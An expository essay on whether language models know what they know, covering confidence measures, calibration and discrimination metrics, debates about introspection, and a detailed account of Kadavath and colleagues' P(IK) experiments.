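# Do Language Models Know What They Know? Confidence About Their Own Competence

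## How models report what they know and how the reports are scored

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, such as by answering a question. Its wrong answers are about as fluent as its right ones, so the wording is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model can estimate its chance of being right. Psychologists study the same ability in people under the name metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. Here, a model "knows" the answer to a question if it tends to answer correctly. To know what it knows, it must at least be generally more confident on the questions it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong.

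In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. We can't tell from the dates alone whether the model had no estimate of its own ignorance or had one and answered anyway. To distinguish the two cases, we need some idea of where a model's confidence could come from.

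### Where the probabilities come from

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It writes by drawing one token from that distribution, appending it to the text and repeating. At "temperature 1", it draws with exactly the probabilities it computed. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens.

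The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, fits these probabilities to an enormous body of text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the objective, which with the sign turned so that lower is better reads

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta).$$

Here $u_i$ is the next token, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and $\Theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This training produces a base model, which continues documents well but makes a poor assistant. To turn it into a better assistant, developers post-train it. They first finetune it on examples of good responses, then usually train it on pairs of better and worse responses, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to mathematics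 problems.

Most of a model's training happens before post-training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage of building an open model family. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then added 50 or 100 billion tokens so the models could handle longer text. For the larger model, these three steps took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. Most of the text, though not all, comes from people. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the second step, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists data generated by other models among the training material.

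The formula has no separate term for confidence, but it rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose that after a certain stretch of text the word "Paris" follows 70% of the time. A model that gives "Paris" probability $p$, and the alternatives the rest, has an average loss of $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, 0.61 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.76 at $p = 0.9$. It is lowest at exactly 0.7 and rises if the model's probability is too low or too high. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. A model that reached the minimum everywhere would be calibrated, meaning that its confidence would match how often it was right. For example, 70% of the answers to which it gave 70% probability would be right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the usual comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a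 70% chance of rain.

No real model reaches the minimum everywhere, so the argument needs a weaker premise. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its final predictions would lower the loss by much. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to whole answers. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it gives its top answer a probability of 70%, it could reduce its loss by lowering that probability whenever it is 70%. The paper assumes that training should already have made such an easy improvement, and supports this assumption with partial proofs and a good deal of experimental evidence.

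Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Calibration broke down on mathematics when the models reasoned step by step first. According to the theory, this is because a model needs some estimate of which answer it is about to give before it writes the first token to make the adjustment just described, and on a long calculation it has none. The estimate concerns the model's own output, and the theory does not require the model to have any separate access to the correct answer.

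Post-training that rewards good answers no longer applies a proper loss to the model's probabilities, so it doesn't directly encourage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models of one lineage and found that finetuning on example responses roughly preserved calibration, while training on preference pairs damaged it. This damage can be easy to repair. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising its temperature to 2.5, which flattens all its probabilities by one common rule, largely fixed the problem on three different tests.

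Post-training does not always hurt calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that finetuning followed by reinforcement learning improved calibration on trivia questions, while either step alone made it worse: the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.042 in a model with only reinforcement learning and by 0.073 in one with only finetuning. The second figure seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that finetuning is fairly harmless, but the models here differ in that they write out long reasoning before they answer.

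### Four measures of confidence

The most direct measure is answer-token probability, the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, so this probability can be used as is. For longer answers, researchers commonly average the log probability over the tokens so that length alone does not lower the score. The average still reflects confidence in the phrasing as well as in the fact.

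P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measure the probability it assigns to (A). The proposed answer usually comes from the same model, but nothing in the text indicates this, and whether the answer is correct is a question about the world rather than about the model.

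P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is an estimate, made before the model answers a question, of how likely it is to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues compare this estimate with the fraction of correct answers among 30 sampled at temperature 1. If 20 are correct, the true value is two thirds. They considered asking the model in words how confident it was that it could answer, with replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They instead added an extra output to the network and trained it on records of which questions the model got right.

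Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is what a model writes about its own certainty, such as a percentage, a phrase like "I'm fairly sure", or a yes or no. It is the only one of the four that an ordinary user sees, and in chat models it is often too high.

Stated confidence is the model's own report, but some of the other measures are readings that researchers take from the model. For example, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) whether its answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but it does not show whether the model uses that information when it writes. Answer-token probability is also a reading, since it does not appear in the text that reaches the user. P(True) falls in between, because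 the researcher asks the model a question but reads the probability behind the reply instead of the reply itself. The trained version of P(IK) resembles a probe because researchers supply the labels and take the reading, although Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the entire model along with the added output.

A model's stated confidence can differ from its internal uncertainty. Anthropic found what it called a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) separates two standards that are easy to confuse in such cases. One compares expressed confidence with accuracy, and the other compares it with the model's internal uncertainty. A report can meet the second standard but fail the first if the internal uncertainty is itself mistaken.

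### Scoring confidence

Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and frequency. Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions by confidence and cut them into ten bins of equal size. With $x_i$ for the average confidence in bin $i$ and $y_i$ for the fraction correct, the error over $N$ bins is

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - x_i|.$$

If the bins differ in size, each gap counts in proportion to the number of answers in it.

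The Brier score skips the bins and compares each confidence $p_i$ with the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - c_i)^2,$$

where $N$ is now the number of answers. Lower is better, and a constant 50% earns 0.25.

Confidence can also be scored on discrimination, which is how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ordered, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

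Two models might each answer the same ten questions and get seven right. Model 1 reports 70% confidence every time. Model 2 reports 90% on the seven it gets right and 20% on the three it gets wrong.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven right answers | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence on the three wrong answers | 70% | 20% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.13 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.019 |
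| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model 1's answers form one group, with confidence 0.7 and frequency 0.7, so the gap is zero. Its AUROC is at chance because every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie. Model 2's answers form two groups. The first has confidence 0.9 and frequency 1, a gap of 0.1, and the second has confidence 0.2 and frequency 0, a gap of 0.2. Weighted by group size, the error is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.13$. Its AUROC is 1 because the right answer has the higher confidence in all 21 pairings.

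Model 1 has the lower calibration error, but its confidence is useless to anyone deciding which answers to trust. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the same criticism with a similar pair. Relabeling Model 2's 90% as 100% and its 20% as 0% would eliminate its calibration error. No relabeling would make Model 1's confidence useful, because it gives the same number for every question. A model can be well calibrated this way by knowing only its overall success rate, so good calibration alone doesn't show that it knows which answers are right.

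Model 2 has the better Brier score here, but the Brier score can also make a model look better than it is. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions wrong and reports 5% confidence every time has an excellent Brier score of 0.0475, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

In real models, too, higher accuracy does not always come with better discrimination. Cacioli asked four open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, 5,000 trivia questions and used the average probability of the answer tokens as the confidence. The least accurate model, with 48% right, had the highest AUROC, 0.847, while the most accurate, with 63% right, had the lowest, 0.760. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and on a second set of questions Cacioli found no relation between accuracy and how informative the confidence was. The figures also depend on the grading. An earlier version of the paper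 used an automatic grader that missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mostly when the answer was inside a longer sentence. Fixing the grader lowered the AUROC of Mistral, one of the four models, from 0.855 to 0.792.

Psychologists also correct for task accuracy. People who are good at a task tend to show a clearer difference in confidence between their right and wrong answers, so raw discrimination mixes task skill with self-monitoring. The psychologists' measure, meta-d′, is the level of task skill at which an ideal observer would produce the confidence ratings a person gave, and they divide it by the person's real skill, d′. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the answers. Cacioli argues that the ratio does not suit open-ended questions, such as asking a model for a name or a date, because it assumes a choice between two alternatives.

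A model could earn an AUROC well above chance just by recognizing which questions are generally hard. Almost any model can name the capital of France, while the birthday of a little-known mathematician is a hard question. Someone who had never used a particular model could use such differences to sort many of its right answers from its wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model trained to predict its own success may have learned to answer "how hard is this question in general?" A high AUROC therefore doesn't show whether a model's confidence tracks what that particular model knows or only features of the question.

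## The argument that human writing cannot supply these reports

The text that a model learns from was mostly written before the model existed, so it can hardly contain a list of what that model knows. This gives some reason to think that accurate confidence must come from somewhere else. The argument has four premises, the third of which follows from the first two, and a conclusion:

1. Human text records what humans know and what they find hard.
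2. A model's pattern of knowledge differs from any writer's and from other models'.
3. So a model that only copied human expressions of confidence could not report accurately, item by item, on what it knows.
4. Some models do give accurate reports of this kind.
5. So those reports draw on the model's own state.

"State" here means the model's parameters and the activations it computes as it reads a question.

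Suppose a forum post reads "I can never remember the capital of Australia. Sydney?" In pretraining, a model lowers its loss by predicting the poster's doubt and mistake, even if it would answer "Canberra" whenever someone asked. When an obituary gives an obscure mathematician's birthday without any sign of doubt, the model lowers its loss by predicting that confident wording, even if it will not retain the date. Each text expresses its writer's level of confidence, so a model that adopted that level for its own answers would be underconfident about the capital and overconfident about the birthday.

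### Why pretraining gives little reason to introspect

Introspection is, roughly, learning about one's own state by looking inward. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the usual stages of training give a model little use for it. In pretraining, a model has to predict text that other people wrote, and knowing about itself doesn't obviously help. People can look inward to predict other people because they share a cognitive architecture, but a language model's internals are probably rather unlike those of the person who wrote the text. Pretraining also gives the model no reason to connect the word "I" with itself. In the essay's example, one Reddit user asks another what they see when they look inward, and whatever the model might find inside itself is not much help in predicting the reply.

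The essay applies the same argument to post-training. Human raters reward answers that users like, and in mathematics or programming a model can often spot bad reasoning by rereading its own text. According to the essay, a sense of uncertainty could help a model be truthful, but this probably doesn't require anything as elaborate as introspection.

Human text does contain many descriptions of introspection, which models can imitate. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was mimicking human self-reports. A reader's comment under *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes training on such text as training in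 acting, but allows that real introspection might be the easiest way to produce a good imitation if a model's processing were close enough to a human's.

The case against introspection is weaker for confidence than for most other inner states. The pretraining loss rewards probabilities that match frequencies, so a model that has barely learned someone's birthday gets a lower loss by spreading its probability over many dates than by putting it all on one. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to be uncertain where it knows little. It does not reward the model for describing that uncertainty, because the descriptions of uncertainty in the training text are about someone else's. An accurate report requires a link between the model's uncertainty and its words, and the dispute is over whether anything in training creates that link.

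*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that introspective abilities emerge from ordinary training, without anyone training for them explicitly. In *Introspective Machines* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever reject the objection that training data offer no direct route to self-knowledge. Introspection could emerge without being directly rewarded, since an ability can arise as a by-product of something else that training rewards.

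### Whether people and models find the same things hard

The first two premises understate how informative human text is. Facts that few people write about are hard for both people and models. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the subjects of factual questions into three groups by their Wikipedia page views. Correct recall was 5% in the least viewed group and 52% in the most viewed.

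On these figures, a model that said "I know" about every subject in the most viewed group and "I don't know" about every subject in the least viewed group would have an AUROC of about 0.79, given equal numbers of questions from the two groups. This rule uses no information about the model, which could learn it from how often names appear in text. But the rule can't separate the 52% of popular subjects that the model gets right from the 48% that it gets wrong, and one kind of error was more common on popular subjects, at 14% compared with 1%.

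Models also resemble one another in their strengths and weaknesses. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) gave five models clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and found that wordplay was the hardest category for all five, while science and places were among the easiest. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how accuracy varied across academic subjects in models from six laboratories. They estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model. This estimate is for whole subjects, so two models could both get 80% in chemistry but miss different questions.

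Other results support the second premise. What is hard for models is often easy for people, and the reverse, even though *Jeopardy!* categories may be hard for all models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), more than 90% of the models could solve 70.4% of the questions that people found hardest on one set of exam questions. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on French trivia. The people's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. On topics unfamiliar to the models, they stayed close to random guessing at every level, so a model that copied a French speaker's sense of difficulty would be overconfident on the beginner questions.

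Even obscurity affects some models more than others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall, the share of the reference facts that a model produced, for entities at three levels of popularity. From the least popular entities to the most popular, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.242 to 0.387, while Llama 4 Scout's rose only from 0.075 to 0.081. An entity's popularity would therefore help predict what GPT-5.4 knows about it, but would be little help for Llama 4 Scout.

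Another problem with the first premise is that text now describes language models as well as people. A model trained on text saying that systems like it are bad at multiplying long numbers can repeat this about itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traced how an open model, OLMo, came to use one such self-description. OLMo's pretraining data contained the phrase "As an AI language model, I don't have", but after four trillion tokens of pretraining the model still gave almost no probability to the stock ending, a denial of inner experience. Finetuning on 0.65 billion tokens of example responses raised that probability about 200-fold and made the phrase the model's default description of itself.

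Descriptions learned this way should fit language models in general, and Blandfort and Pawar found a similar pattern when models predicted their own accuracy. They showed each model the exact test questions and asked it to predict its success rate in each subject. The predictions correlated at 0.43 with the measured rates. When the same models predicted how "capable AI agents in general" would do, the correlation was 0.40. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not trace the predictions to any text.

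The first premise therefore needs to be broader. Text records what people find hard and, increasingly, what language models tend to get wrong. It still does not record which particular questions a new model answers correctly and which it fails.

### What post-training can supply

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that training a language model to copy human answers teaches it to make things up. He gave an example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder. If a model learned in pretraining that Star Wars is science fiction, then finetuning it to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked "What is the genre of Star Wars?" teaches it to say what it knows. If it never learned of the spin-off film about Han Solo, then finetuning it to answer "Solo" when asked about that film teaches it to answer without knowing. Finetuning a model to say it doesn't know something it does know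 teaches it to withhold knowledge.

Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the people who write the examples can't avoid this problem because they don't know what the model knows. Copying another model has the same problem. A model trained to imitate GPT's answers will learn to assert facts that it doesn't know but GPT did, and to decline questions that it could answer but GPT couldn't.

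Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Because the scores depend on what this model got right, they carry information that no human text contains. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a medium-low score for declining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. If these scores are 1, 0 and −3, and the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering scores $p - 3(1-p)$ on average, which is better than declining only when $p > 0.75$. To get the highest average score, the model must decide whether to answer based on its own chance of being right. This requires some estimate of that chance, which Schulman thought models had, at least on simple questions.

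Readers of Goldberg's post disputed how much harm imitation does. One cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman had co-written and which found that models finetuned only on examples made things up less often than models that also had reinforcement learning. Another replied that this held only for the largest model. Several argued that finetuning all of a model's parameters could add "Solo" to what it knows. Goldberg had already addressed part of this objection in the post, arguing that memorizing the answer is harmless, but that developers want finetuning to carry over to new questions, and the model then applies the habit of answering without knowing to those questions too. How often this happens is an empirical question. The objections don't affect the third premise, because an example written without regard to a model's knowledge can't teach the model about that knowledge.

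Labels taken from a model's own answers can supply the information about its competence that human writing lacks. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposes using such labels on a large scale. Perez and Long are interested in whether AI systems could have experiences or desires that matter morally, which no one can check directly. They accept that existing models' statements about pain or thirst mostly echo human writing and the incentives of later training. They would therefore train models on many questions about the models themselves that researchers can check, in the hope that the models learn to answer from their internal states and continue to do so on questions that researchers can't check. As one precedent, they cite Lin and colleagues (2022), who trained a model to state in words how likely it was to answer correctly.

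Perez and Long also identify the main risk, which is that a trained model might answer from what they call extrospective evidence, such as human statements or papers about AI, and still get the checkable questions right. They propose controlling for such evidence and using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for the states behind the reports. They warn that the training could alter the states it was supposed to reveal.

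For knowledge, this risk creates a gap between the fourth premise and the conclusion. A model graded on thousands of its own answers could learn that it usually fails on birthdays and usually succeeds on capitals, a fact about itself that no human need have written down. But it could apply this fact to a new question just by recognizing that the question asks for a birthday, without checking whether it has retained that particular date. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) gives a similar example. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" is probably not introspective if the model received many corrections on such problems, because another model could draw the same conclusion from the corrections.

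### What would establish that the reports are accurate

The fourth premise, that some models report accurately on what they know, is an empirical claim, and at first sight the evidence for it is strong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had models from two families answer 100 trivia questions and state their confidence in each answer. After corrections for errors in the test, the AUROC was 0.956 for one and 0.937 for the other.

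But the models made only nine and eight errors, so each figure depends on how the model rated a handful of wrong answers. A larger sample would fix that, but a model that is good at judging how hard questions are in general might still score well.

The reports support the argument only if they are accurate on new questions and contain information that general difficulty does not. One way to check is to compare two models on questions that one answers correctly and the other wrongly. After adjusting for any difference in the models' overall confidence, the model that is right should tend to be more confident. General difficulty can't produce this pattern, because both models face the same question.

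Van Duijn and colleagues note in their overview that evidence is mixed on the wider question of whether models have special access to themselves. Models finetuned to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained on that behavior, but models' judgments about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Four definitions of introspection

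Researchers disagree about what makes a report introspective, which explains some of their disagreement about results. Binder and colleagues define introspection by excluding training data as the source. A model M1 introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" does not count, because the finetuning data or the prompt probably contains it. The definition leaves open how M1 reaches the fact. It closely fits the argument about human writing because it requires that the training text could not have supplied the report.

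Comșa and Shanahan propose a less demanding, "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. The account of the elephant poem does not meet this definition. For an example that does, they asked Gemini to estimate whether its temperature setting was high or low. At a low setting, it correctly answered that the temperature was relatively low, and explained that its responses had been consistent. The temperature had affected the words and the words informed the estimate, so there was a causal link.

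Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can say correctly whether they have a fever, but they learned it the way anyone else would. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process by which a system learns about itself must be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

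They tested four GPT and Gemini models on the temperature task. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence on request and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The models also judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models given the same prompt and sentence. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova (2025) likewise rejects as too permissive the related view that a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behavior.

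Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its training included that phrase fails here.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through the model's own output. A model that infers that someone has manipulated it, because its earlier replies look strange, fails here.
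- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the state as a state of its own before or while it reports it. If researchers stimulate neurons that make a model say "love", it may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without having registered any such thought.

Lindsey did not demonstrate the last condition directly, and it is the hardest to establish. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) explains why privileged access is not enough to meet it. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. The rule would reliably detect tampering from the model's internal state, but it would not represent the activations as its own.

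The definitions differ on whether an accurate statement such as "I don't know that person's birthday" counts. For Binder and colleagues, it counts if a stronger model with the same training data could not have said it. For Song and colleagues, it counts only if no outsider could do as well with the same amount of computation or less, for example by asking the model for the birthday 30 times and checking whether the dates agree. For Lindsey, the model must also have registered its ignorance as a fact about itself. The argument about human writing has a weaker conclusion, that the report must draw on the model's state, whether or not the model represents that state as its own.

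### Three tests

Given these objections, a model could be right about its own knowledge in several ways without drawing on its state at the time. Three questions help distinguish them: is the report specific to the model, does it change when the model's knowledge changes, and does it come from a process inside the model?

| Possible source of an accurate report | Specific to the model? | Changes with its knowledge? | Route inside the model? |
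|---|---|---|---|
| How hard the question is in general | No | No | No |
| A learned record of which kinds of question the model got right | Yes | No | No |
| The model's own written attempts at an answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| An internal signal that depends on what the model has retained | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last column, "yes" means that the model's present knowledge reaches the report without passing through text.

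Researchers can test whether a report is specific to the model by comparing it with a prediction that uses no information about that model, made by another model or by a classifier that sees only the question. This comparison can overturn apparent evidence of introspection. In earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input alone, and these predicted the labels about as well as the models had, or better.

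Researchers can change what a model knows to test whether its reports depend on its present knowledge or on a learned record of past results. They can teach it a new fact and then ask whether it knows the answer, without training it on any new reports. The question's wording and general difficulty stay the same. A report that depends on present knowledge should change, while one that depends on the record should go out of date. Blandfort and Pawar encountered this problem of outdated records when they finetuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models became better at predicting the recorded behavior, but the finetuning also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behavior before finetuning.

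A report can pass both of these tests and still come from text that anyone could read. A model might write three different birthdays for the same person and report low confidence because they disagree. That report is useful, but a reader of the same text could reach the same conclusion. Researchers can rule this out by asking for the report before the model has written anything. They can also intervene on the activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changes a model's hidden states while holding the visible text fixed, so any systematic change in the report must come from the hidden states. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate behavior alone often cannot establish introspection, and that researchers also need mechanistic evidence of a causal process shared by the behavior and the report. For knowledge, that means finding the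 activations that carry information about whether the model can answer, and showing that changing them changes the confidence it reports.

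## Training a model to predict whether it knows the answer

Much of the research on this question repeats or refines experiments that Kadavath and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2022. They trained models to predict, before giving any answer, the probability of answering a question correctly, or P(IK). They called this "fundamentally a question about the model itself", because different models know the answers to different questions. But they worried that the model could instead be learning "how hard is this question in general?", so they ran two more experiments to distinguish between these possibilities.

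### How the training works

Kadavath and colleagues used base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with short answers. The procedure had five steps:

1. The model answers each question 30 times at temperature 1. Ten other trivia questions with their answers come first, so that the model nearly always replies in the expected format.
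2. A program compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong.
3. Each of the 30 attempts becomes a training example, which consists of the question and a label, "I know" if the attempt was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong. The example does not include the attempted answer.
4. The researchers add a value head to the model. This is a small extra output that turns the model's activations at the last token of the question into a single probability.
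5. They finetune the whole model, along with the new head, to predict the labels.

A question that the model got right 20 times out of 30 therefore appears 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". If the model got $k$ attempts right and the head predicts $p$, the average loss on that question is

$$L(p) = -\frac{k}{30}\log p - \left(1 - \frac{k}{30}\right)\log(1-p),$$

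which is lowest at $p = k/30$. The contradictory labels thus have the same effect as one "soft" label equal to the share of correct answers. Individually, they are noisy, and Kadavath and colleagues found that they needed unusually large batches, of 7,680 examples, for the training to work well.

Like the pretraining loss, this loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards calibration. If a head could recognize only that a question asks for a birthday, it would minimize the loss by predicting the model's average success rate on birthday questions for every such question.

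Kadavath and colleagues had hoped that a model trained to write its confidence as a percentage would adapt to new tasks after seeing a few examples, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they chose the value head. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) later trained models to say yes or no when asked whether they knew the answer.

The share of correct answers is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the counterexample "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". About three quarters of the integers in that range are composite, so a model that picked among them at random would appear to have a P(IK) of about 0.75.

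### Results on trivia and on other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right, and used these labels to compute AUROC. On TriviaQA questions kept out of training, the 52-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.864. The estimates were very well calibrated, more so for the larger models than for the smallest.

The researchers then applied the trivia-trained predictor, without further training, to four other tasks. The arithmetic problems ranged from adding single digits to multiplying three-digit numbers. In Lambada, the model has to supply a missing word in a passage. In the Python task, it has to write a function that passes a test. GSM8K consists of school math word problems. For comparison, the researchers trained another predictor on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and Python together. Neither predictor was trained on GSM8K.

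| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The transfer to arithmetic is the most striking result, since the predictor separated known from unknown problems better there than on the trivia it had trained on. General difficulty also explains this result most easily. The problems include 4 plus 9 and 622 times 363 minus 596. Anyone could guess which of these a language model is more likely to get right, and could sort many of the others by the length of the numbers alone.

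Lambada has no such obvious clue, and the trivia-trained predictor did only a little better than chance on it. It gave low estimates to nearly every passage, including the many that the model could complete. Its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always predicting 50%.

Calibration often failed to transfer to new tasks, even when discrimination did. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained predictor ranked the problems in nearly the right order, but its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on arithmetic. The predictors were mostly underconfident on new tasks. The head may have learned which P(IK) to assign to an internal signal on trivia questions, while the same signal may correspond to a different success rate on other kinds of question.

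Adding training tasks improved the predictions on every test, but for arithmetic, Lambada and Python, this is partly because those tasks were now in the training data. GSM8K was not, so it is a better test of whether varied training carries over to a new task. AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752, although the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The improvement in the GSM8K Brier score is weaker evidence, because the model failed most of the problems and a low estimate for every problem would have scored well.

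Transfer also improved with size. After training on trivia alone, larger models generally had a higher AUROC on arithmetic, Lambada and Python. This could mean that larger models have a better sense of what they know, or that they are better at judging how hard a task is.

### Two models that know different things

To tell these explanations apart, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture and roughly equal ability but different training data. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger quantity of lower-quality web text. The researchers then trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA.

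A and B succeeded and failed on many of the same questions, so the researchers focused on the questions that only one of them answered correctly, which later researchers call the disagreement subset. The test set had 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did.

| Which model was right | Mean estimate by A | Mean estimate by B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

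Each model was more confident on the questions it got right. A's average confidence fell by 0.055 from the first row to the second, while B's rose by 0.068. Neither the general difficulty of the questions nor a difference in the models' overall confidence would normally produce this pattern.

The differences are small, but the choice of questions probably doesn't explain them. Even if the estimates were spread as widely as possible between 0 and 1, the standard error of each difference would be only about 0.026. This calculation leaves out chance variation in training, though, and the paper has only one pair of models.

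A difference of about six percentage points is also not much use in practice. When A was right and B was wrong, A's average estimate was below 50%. Kadavath and colleagues saw "some signal" of model-specific information, with room for improvement. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) later found a modest advantage of this kind with three newer models on factual questions, but not on mathematics.

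The result could still come from a learned record of which topics each model answers well, since each had trained on its own right and wrong answers. If A was good at opera and B at pop music, each value head could have learned to give high estimates for its own model's strong topic.

### Crossing the training data

The second experiment addresses this by giving both models the same record to learn from. Kadavath and colleagues trained one copy of A and one copy of B to predict which questions A gets right. They trained another copy of each to predict which questions B gets right. This produced four predictors, with these AUROCs:

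| | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Starting from B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

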